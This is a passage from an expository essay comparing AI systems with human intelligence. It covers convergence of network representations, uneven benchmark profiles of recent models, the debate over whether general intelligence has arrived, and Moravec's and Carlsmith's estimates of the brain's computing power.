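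Chatbots thus seem to store more facts per connection than people do, but to learn much less from each sentence. These differences may be related. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so a person has some 40,000 synapses for every second of experience. With so many synapses and so little experience, a brain gains little by packing facts tightly, and can use connections to learn quickly or to make up for unreliable cells. A language model has far more training text than parameters, which favours compact storage. Hinton's comparison is good evidence that the number of connections alone does not determine how much a system knows, but it does not show that chatbots learn better in general.

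### Looking things up

A model can avoid the storage limit by keeping facts outside its parameters. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2022), Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues gave a language model access to a database of 2 trillion tokens. The model predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which had 25 times as many parameters.

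Retrieval still requires storage, because the information sits in a database that takes up far more space than the model. The model must also store enough information to find the right passage and interpret it, so a network too small to hold a vocabulary cannot use retrieval.

Tools can also perform steps that a model would do badly itself. A language model that can run programs can write or call a solver for a hard Sudoku instead of solving it in its own layers. Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest that a large language model could use small looped networks in the same way, giving them the narrow problems they are good at.

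## Tests of whether separately trained systems come to represent the world alike

If training can reach only a small part of the space of possible minds, as Pope argues, then networks that different people build and train should end up alike inside. Researchers test this by comparing the networks' representations. A network's representation of an item, such as a picture or sentence, is the list of numbers its units produce in response.

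The numbers two networks produce for the same picture cannot be compared directly, because one network may produce 768 and the other 4,096, and no unit in one has to do the same job as any unit in the other. Researchers therefore give both networks the same set of items and check whether items with similar numbers in one network also have similar numbers in the other.

### An example with four items

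Suppose that three systems each represent an item by a single number.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Elephant | 1 | 30 | 8 |
| Bicycle | 5 | 90 | 1 |
| Lorry | 7 | 100 | 10 |

In A and B, the mouse and the elephant are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the bicycle and the lorry. The two systems share every nearest neighbour, so they score 1, although none of their numbers match. System C seems to sort by size. It puts the mouse next to the bicycle and the elephant next to the lorry, so it scores 0 against A.

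With more items, researchers usually compare each item's *k* nearest neighbours. The score is the average share of those neighbours that the two systems have in common. Two unrelated systems compared on *n* items score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average. In the example that is one third, so agreement on so few items would be weak evidence.

Other measures also compare distances. A puts the mouse and the elephant half as far apart as the bicycle and the lorry, while B puts them twice as far apart. A and B therefore match on neighbours but not on distances, and much of the dispute over real networks is about this difference.

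### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this view, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, and a good enough network can infer what that world is like from either.

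"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training method and data. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. They set *k* to 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the score reached only 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption had on average 1.6 of their ten neighbours in common, compared with about 0.1 of ten for unrelated systems. The researchers left open whether this shows strong agreement obscured by noise or large differences still to explain.

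Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of this convergence. Each new task rules out some representations, so few can serve many tasks. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, and the researchers expect this tendency to grow with size.

They also give a proof for an idealised world. Consider a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. In its ideal solution, the similarity of *a* and *b* equals, apart from a constant,

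log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5% and both in 2%, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is log 4. Suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share a picture or a sentence. The probabilities are then the same for pictures and sentences, so a network trained on either learns the same similarities.

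Real pictures and sentences do not correspond exactly. Huh and colleagues note that words may not convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech. They found that longer captions raised the agreement, as one would expect if short captions leave out much of what a picture shows.

### How the measure affects the result

Large networks can look alike even when unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced this to two causes. Measures that compare all the items at once give higher scores when representations contain more numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one this way gives 768 chances to find a good match by luck.

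Their remedy is to shuffle the items, so that pictures go with the wrong captions, and repeat the whole analysis many times. This gives a threshold *c* that chance rarely exceeds. A raw score *s* above the threshold becomes

(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

and anything lower becomes zero. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, shrinks to 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One widely used measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks by whether they treat the same pairs of items as similar. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, and named this weaker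 claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even the agreement about neighbours, because it was measured on only about a thousand items. In such a small set, the nearest item to a particular car may be some other vehicle, and both models will pick it because nothing is closer. Among millions of items, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the set from 1,024 items to 15 million, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

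Some of that fall is to be expected because, with *k* fixed at 10, a larger set tests agreement on finer distinctions, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle*. But two language models from one family, or two vision models trained in different ways, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the drop also reflects a difference in what vision and language models treat as alike. When Koepke and colleagues instead set *k* to 1% of the items, agreement between vision and language models stayed about the same as the set grew, so the models agree on broad categories even though they organise the details differently.

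Longer captions increased agreement at first, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models. Missing detail in the captions therefore explains only part of the gap.

Agreement between language and vision models also hasn't kept rising as Huh and colleagues expected. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models no longer followed the earlier trend, and their agreement with vision models levelled off. The trend partly continued on tests closer to plain text prediction.

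Researchers still dispute whether networks agree on the overall arrangement of items. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items in each model into a tree with the smallest total length. In the example above, A and B both give the chain mouse, elephant, bicycle, lorry. More capable models agreed more on these links, even after correction for chance, but the trend faded as the researchers required the lengths of the links to match too.

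Shi and colleagues reply that such a tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links the models shared, so the trees mostly repeat the earlier finding about neighbours. Shi and colleagues also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a genuine trend when applied to the best match among many layers. When they chose the layers in advance, the overall arrangements still became more alike as language models grew.

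### Shared data, tasks and designs

Networks may also resemble one another because they learned from the same material. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that developers of today's large models cannot make their training data fully independent, because most of these models learn from the same web pages, books and encyclopaedia articles.

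In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks and found that the more training examples the two networks shared, the more similar their representations usually were. In another experiment, both networks saw the same images of digits and coloured shapes but learned different labels. Their representations were least similar when one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, and became more similar as their labels overlapped more.

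Overlap in data and tasks together predicted similarity better than either did alone. The effect of tasks supports one of the causes that Huh and colleagues proposed. Because data also had an effect, some of the similarity between commercial models probably comes from their developers training them on the same parts of the web. Li and colleagues' experiments don't show how much, because they used only small networks and both networks in a pair had the same design.

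A shared design can make models similar without any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA score of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, so by that measure training made the models less similar. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, which uses a different measure, found almost no similarity between untrained models. How much similarity comes from design therefore depends heavily on the measure.

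Some agreement between vision models is too specific for their design to explain. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) rotated the representations of several trained vision models into a common space. The researchers could then take one model's response to a picture and find another model's response to the same picture among 5,000 at least 64% of the time, compared with 0.02% by guessing. Results from untrained networks were largely unrelated to those from trained ones.

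### Comparisons with brains and human errors

To compare a network with a brain, researchers record brain activity while a person or animal takes in pictures or sentences. They then fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the network's numbers, and test it on new pictures or sentences. Huh and colleagues cite such studies as further support for their hypothesis, though they made no recordings themselves. One of these studies, by Daniel Yamins and colleagues (2014), linked a network's skill at recognising objects to how well it matches the visual system. Other studies suggest that general-purpose representations and the choice of training data matter more to the match than the particular task.

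*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) draws a prediction from the hypothesis. If models are approaching a representation that brains already have, then a model should match brain recordings better when it is larger, trained for longer or given pictures as well as text. The evidence from vision has been mixed since at least 2018, when Martin Schrimpf and colleagues ranked vision models by their likeness to the primate brain. They found that models that were better at recognizing objects also matched the brain better, but that this link weakened among the most accurate models.

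Even a steady rise would be hard to interpret, because a larger network gives the formula more numbers to fit and more layers in which to find a good match. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that such fits can inflate a network's score, and that changing the measure can change which network looks most like a brain.

Fitting networks to human data can also hide differences between them. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used people's choices of the odd one out among pictures of objects. The networks' original representations of 1,854 pictures correlated with one another at only about 0.2 to 0.5. After the researchers adjusted each network to reproduce the human choices, the networks looked much more alike. A good match after such an adjustment may therefore be due as much to the adjustment as to the network.

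Errors offer a comparison that needs no fitting. If a person and a network each recognise 90% of a set of pictures, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. They should therefore agree on 82% by chance. Error consistency measures how far the real agreement exceeds this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 91% of the pictures, the result is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. If they fail on exactly the same pictures, it is 1.

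Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced this measure in 2020. They found that image classifiers tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, but that their errors matched people's only slightly more often than chance would predict. Systems can therefore converge without coming to see as people do. Those classifiers were small by present standards, so the result may not hold for newer models.

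### What similar representations leave open

Similar representations show that two systems draw similar distinctions, but not what either system will do with them. Two chess players can understand a position equally well while one tries to win and the other, playing a child, tries to lose. Similarity tests also don't measure speed, so a network would get a perfect score when compared with a copy of itself on a chip a thousand times faster. They can miss differences in memory too, since a system that remembers every conversation could represent a picture exactly as one that starts afresh each time does.

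*Convergence Without Understanding* gives evidence of such a gap in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their representations were most alike early in processing a question, before the models settled on an answer, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Koepke and colleagues cite studies of the reverse case, in which networks behaved alike although their representations did not match.

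It is also unclear what the networks are converging on. *Reality and Practice* accepts that they are becoming more alike, but objects that the proof by Huh and colleagues concerns how often things occur together in the data, and does not show that these frequencies reflect the reality behind the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two networks represent the same thing.

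People produced most of the data that these models learn from. They decided what to photograph and what to write in the caption, so a vision model and a language model may agree partly because both have learned what people notice. Huh and colleagues add that developers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available chips. Either habit, like the human-made data, could make models converge even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible. Huh and colleagues also expect that systems built for a single narrow purpose might not converge at all.

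Scientific models provide a better test, since most of them learn from atoms and molecules instead of human text. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Although some read a molecule as a string of symbols and others as the positions of its atoms in space, their representations resembled one another, in some cases more than those of vision and language models do. The better a model was at predicting a material's energy, the more its representations resembled those of the best model.

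However, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information when given structures very different from their training data. These representations were alike overall mainly because they left out so much, so a high similarity score can reflect missing information as well as shared information. Many of the models had also trained on the same collection of materials, and the choice of training data affected their representations more than their design did. The study is good evidence that networks can converge without learning from human text, but much weaker evidence that they would converge without learning from the same data.

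## How deployed AI systems differ from people in their strengths and failures

Networks can represent the world in similar ways and still differ in what they can do, so comparing machines with people also means comparing their performance. Most such comparisons assume the linear model of intelligence, which ranks all minds on one scale. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, ranks low because it does only one thing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly at human level, and superintelligence ranks above it because it beats people at practically everything. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no such scale exists.

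### The trouble with a single scale

"Human-level" is a poor benchmark for AI because its meaning shifts. People regarded chess as a peak of human intellect until computers mastered it, then stopped seeing it that way. The term is also vague, since nobody knows how much strength in one ability should make up for weakness in another. And it favours what humans are good at. People have a small working memory and do arithmetic slowly, but few would count that against their general intelligence.

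Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, high scores may go with other abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this link holds for one species at best. A machine's high score is therefore weak evidence of what else it can do.

They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The number of possible goals and environments is enormous. Any overall score has to give each of them a weight, and the result can depend heavily on the weights chosen.

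| | Algebra | Programming | Tidying a kitchen | Score with weights of 40%, 40%, 20% | Score with weights of 20%, 20%, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 80 | 20 | 72 | 46 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 70 | 62 | 66 |

A wins with the first set of weights, scoring 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 72, but B wins with the second, and they tie at 63.3 with equal weights. Facts about the two systems don't determine which weights are right.

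But if A did at least as well as B on all three tasks, no choice of weights would put B ahead. The argument works only when each system is better than the other on at least one task, and we would have to measure how often that happens.

One reply is to choose the weights on principle. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, use the name "realists" for researchers who think intelligence is a single capacity that every system has to some degree. Their main example is a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which adds up an agent's performance *V* in every environment *μ*, each with a weight *w*:

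intelligence = Σ *w*(*μ*) × *V*(*μ*)

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, using the same 2^−length rule that one can apply to programs for minds, so the result again depends on the choice of programming language.

Pluralists hold that there are many kinds of intelligence with no common measure. A desert ant, for example, finds its way home by tracking distances and directions, which works in a featureless desert and would fail in a forest. But if every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes between them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this problem by allowing that some systems are broader than others, though judging breadth also means deciding which tasks to count.

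### Savant systems and strange intelligence

The writer Kevin Kelly made an earlier version of this case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He compared the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with humans on the top rung. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but this does not put squirrels above people. Kelly placed human minds in a corner of the space of possible intelligences and concluded that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. That goes too far, because a system that beat people at every task they care about could fairly be called smarter than humans.

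The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI systems that far exceed people in some abilities and fall well short in others. Chatbots are her main example. To become indistinguishable from a normal person, they would have to get worse at many things and better at others. She warns that anyone who waits for human-like AI as a sign that superintelligence is near may therefore miss it.

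Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the label "savant". They contrast, more generally, familiar intelligence, which resembles human intelligence, with strange intelligence, which doesn't. A system can be familiar or strange outwardly, in what it does, or inwardly, in how it does it. They count speed and the balance of serial and parallel work among the inward features, so a very fast machine with sparse wiring is inwardly strange whatever it does. Tests can show whether its pattern of successes and failures is also strange.

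### Scores on many separate abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, makes each worth ten points, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
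| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The three points for speed are surprisingly few for programs that run on chips millions of times faster than neurons. Both models could read, write and calculate quickly, but most of the speed tests involve images, sounds or moving a mouse, which GPT-4 couldn't handle and GPT-5 handled slowly.

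GPT-5's total in the table depends on how the ten abilities are weighted. Doubling the weight of its three best abilities would raise the total from 57% to 66%, and doubling the weight of its three worst would lower it to 49%. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would give zero, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and that the total could mislead. They say that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. But GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

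The same contrast appears in a larger set of tests. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, compared six general-purpose models on 34 visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on all 30 abilities for which both had scores. Astra therefore ranks higher on those abilities however they are weighted, but whether it ranks above people depends on the weights, because each does better on some abilities.

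| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with diagrams | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Reading documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Understanding medical images | 86.0 | 45.5 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Recognising what a picture shows | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

Astra scored higher than people on five of the 16 abilities with a human score, two of them only slightly, and lower on the other 11. The human scores come from many separate tests, so an individual's scores would be more uneven than these. For example, few people without training would score near 82 in pathology.

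Astra also beat specialised programs at finding and outlining objects in pictures, which counts against Kelly's claim that a general-purpose mind cannot outperform specialised ones. But its best 3D reconstructions had about 2.3 times as much error as a specialised program's. Across such results, Rasheed and colleagues see the models doing well at working out what an image means and worse at measuring it exactly or reproducing it.

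Even within one field, the leading models have different strengths. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on about a hundred programming tasks. The scores of the top two, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 across tasks. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and Astra on six. Some of this difference may be chance, since each model tried each task only five times. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led at handling objects but trailed Astra at planning, so which model looks better depends on the mix of tasks.

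### Strong and weak at once

A model can score very differently on the same test under different set-ups. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% under one set-up and 99.9% under another.

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up uses features designed by OpenAI that also preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard set-up.

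The gap therefore reflects memory more than the ability to work out rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar case. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics but did badly on ARC-AGI-3. With the two settings on, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

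The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models from different companies. For comparing models with people, the case for the other set-up is stronger than it looks, because human players don't forget their reasoning between moves. Many reports mistakenly mixed the two. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, they compared Astra's 99.9% on the other set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up.

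AI systems are also uneven in reliability, and a model that sometimes completes long tasks may be reliable only on much shorter ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, but 80% of the time only on tasks of 27 minutes. METR fits a smooth curve to such results, and a curve of this kind through these two points gives a 90% success rate only for tasks of about seven minutes.

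Because the model's success rate falls so gradually as tasks get longer, the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to whether the model will fail it. This fits the idea of strange intelligence, but it would be stronger evidence if compared with the same curve for individual people, because experts also fail at some short tasks and finish some long ones.

The clearest elementary errors are visual. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave models 85 picture puzzles of 17 kinds, such as following a tangled rope to its end or counting patches of a certain shape. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine (10.6%) and none in 11 of the 17 kinds. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Some models stopped counting after five or six of ten items, or guessed where a line ended without following it.

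More reasoning barely helped. Programs that let the models write and run their own image-processing code solved 24.7% to 50.6% of the problems. Zhang and colleagues think the models don't routinely return to a picture to check a guess. A model typically receives an image once, as a fixed series of tokens, whereas a bumblebee counting shapes flies from one to the next. If they are right, the failures come from how the model takes in pictures and may have little to do with how many connections it has.

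Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against reading too much into one bizarre mistake, since falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack intelligence. But these failures occurred across six models and many kinds of puzzle, so they are more than a single blind spot. The researchers designed the puzzles to expose this weakness, however, so the scores don't show how often it matters in ordinary use.

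Astra came out too late for that study, but *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested how well it controlled robots. It matched or beat the best published results on most of 12 tests, and it deliberately moved its camera to see what it needed for the next step. But it often had trouble telling whether it had completed a task, and it could lose track of its own actions, for example by leaving a refrigerator open.

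*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces one case of such unevenness to its cause. The researchers trained small networks on a task that required an intermediate calculation. The networks learned the part of the calculation that the task usually needed and represented the rest poorly. Their average error was tiny, but on specially constructed inputs some of their probabilities were wrong by about 25 percentage points. Large models may fail in the same way, because training rewards them for doing well on typical examples. But nobody has shown that this mechanism explains large models' failures, and it explained only some of those in the small networks.

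### One index for many tests

Models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models that answered without written reasoning and combined each model's results into one figure, which correlated strongly with accuracy on most of the individual tests. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found that AI systems' abilities correlate highly with the amount of computation used in training.

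This is a serious objection to part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case. A single score loses a lot of information only if abilities vary independently, and among language models they mostly rise together.

But a strong correlation between models' scores on different tasks doesn't make the models comparable with people. Suppose three successive models score 80, 85 and 90 in mathematics, and 10, 15 and 20 in counting. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one index can rank the models without error. A person who scores 60 on both is worse than every model at mathematics and better than every model at counting, so the index has no obvious place for that person. The models' scores may rise together because their developers use similar methods and data, and scale them up each year.

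AI systems also keep overcoming their weaknesses. GPT-5 got full marks for recognising letters within words, a task on which GPT-4 scored zero. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people to learn a new game. But with the more generous set-up, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels.

Such progress is easy to underestimate because researchers replace tests that models have mastered with new ones that models fail, so a list of current failures will always look bad. But the new tests have also uncovered weaknesses that the old ones missed, as Zhang and colleagues' puzzles did when models were close to full marks on older vision tests.

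### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

In February 2026, days before Chilson and Schwitzgebel's paper, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that current systems already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their argument and several philosophers' replies.

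Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They say that there is no sharp threshold for it, and that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They argue that if we judge language models the same way, there is already more evidence of their intelligence than we require for any individual person. They add that a system can be intelligent without setting its own goals or having a body.

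Tim Maudlin replies that behaviour alone is not enough to show intelligence. A table that listed a good answer to every possible question would pass any written test without being intelligent. Maudlin accepts that such a table would be far too large to build, but he thinks it shows that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. We can infer intelligence from a person's answers because we know they come from a human brain, and we lack that knowledge about a computer.

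Daniel Story argues that it is inconsistent to define AGI as the ability to do almost everything people can do and then dismiss skilled movement as an anthropocentric demand. Kenny Easwaran questions whether people have general intelligence at all. If they don't, as Kelly also holds, matching people would not make a machine general.

Much of the dispute is about how uneven a general intelligence may be. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that whether AI systems qualify depends on the definition. The systems of 2025 fail the one used by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires them to match an educated adult across the whole range of abilities. Chen and colleagues require much less. A person with severe amnesia might, like these systems, score close to zero for storing memories, and most of us would still call that person generally intelligent. This supports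 Chen and colleagues' use of the term, though the machines' mix of strengths and weaknesses is still unlike a typical human's.

### Telling a lasting difference from a passing gap

A weakness that reflects a difference in kind should persist through several generations of models from different developers even as their other scores rise, while a passing gap should shrink. GPT-4's trouble with letters was a passing gap. The weakness in memory storage looks more lasting, though two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

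Changing a model's set-up can help show whether a failure comes from the model itself. Much of Astra's trouble with ARC-AGI-3 disappeared once it could keep its reasoning, so that part was not a fixed limit of the model. Tools only partly reduced the failures on Zhang and colleagues' puzzles, so those failures are more likely to reflect a limit of the model itself.

In pathology, a specialised program scored 57.1, compared with 23.8 for Astra. At restoring damaged images, a specialised program scored 30.7, while the five general-purpose models with a score got between 17.2 and 17.7. At least part of each gap must therefore come from how developers build and train general-purpose models, rather than from a limit on all machines.

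Matching human scores on every test would not make a machine's intelligence familiar. A model and a group of people could each answer 95% of questions correctly but miss different ones, which measuring error consistency would reveal.

A fair test would also require researchers to choose the tasks before seeing where models fail, and to give all of them to the same people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes something close to this. It would compare each system with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, but the profiles it shows are hypothetical.

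Even a gap that met all these conditions might depend on a design that developers could change. Current models store few lasting memories because their parameters normally stay fixed after training. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting these parameters as the model gains experience. If that raised the memory score to a typical adult's, it would show that the most persistent gap in their table resulted from an engineering choice.

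## Estimates of machine intelligence drawn from brain comparisons

Researchers can't test a machine that nobody has built yet, so many writers estimate its intelligence by comparing computers with brains. They choose a quantity, such as neurons, synapses or FLOP/s (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second), and find an animal that has about as much of it as the machine. They then infer that the machine could be about as clever as that animal. To forecast when machines will match people, they extend the trend in computer prices until a machine with as much of that quantity as a human brain becomes affordable.

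Estimating a machine's intelligence by comparing it with a brain works only if the quantity compared means much the same in both, and if ability rises with it in a similar way. The method also assumes that abilities fit on one scale, which is doubtful because current systems perform unevenly across tests.

### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood its job fairly well, and robot-vision programs did something similar. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which reports edges or movement in one patch of the image. Moravec assumed ten reports a second, and knew that a program needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection:

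1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second

Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10^9 instructions a second. He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large, which gave 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain, or 1,000 for each of its 100 billion neurons. At that rate, a housefly, which he assumed has 100,000 neurons, would need 10^8 instructions a second, about the power of the computer in Navlab, a self-driving vehicle of the 1990s.

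Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, about one-thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that share, so the agreement only weakly supports the estimate.

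In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recorded how his estimates had changed. They grew a hundredfold from the 1970s to the 1990s, mostly because he changed what he counted. In the 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got 10^12 operations a second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

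In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith scaled up Moravec's figure for the retina in several ways.

| Quantity used to scale up | Brain compared with retina | Operations a second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10^12 |
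| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 10^14 to 10^15 |

The starting figure is the same in every row, so the choice of quantity alone can change the answer by a factor of 1,000.

Moravec's hardware forecast did well. In the 1980s he predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach 10^13 operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. By Carlsmith's figures, a chip costing about $10,000 could do ten times that in 2020.

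Moravec's forecast for robots was less accurate. In 1998 he expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), he proposed that robots should develop in stages that parallel the evolution of the human brain, because most intuitive intelligence is unconscious and needs a great deal of computing power and stored knowledge. Machine abilities did not develop in that order. Language models were solving hard mathematics problems while robots still had trouble with kitchen tasks.

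Hanson's questions in the same exchange exposed a gap in the argument. If progress depends on how powerful a typical researcher's computer is, he asked, why not fire most of the researchers and give supercomputers to the rest? Moravec had written that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to do the work of one person, so AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. But developers can copy a trained system millions of times, so one very expensive training run may pay for itself even if running a single copy on the same machine would not.

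### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software.

The mechanistic method adds up the work of the brain's parts. If 10^14 to 10^15 synapses each carry 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations for each signal, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

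The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, as Moravec did with the retina. Newer networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells would need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence, partly because predicting a cell's spikes may take much more computation than finding the edges in a picture.

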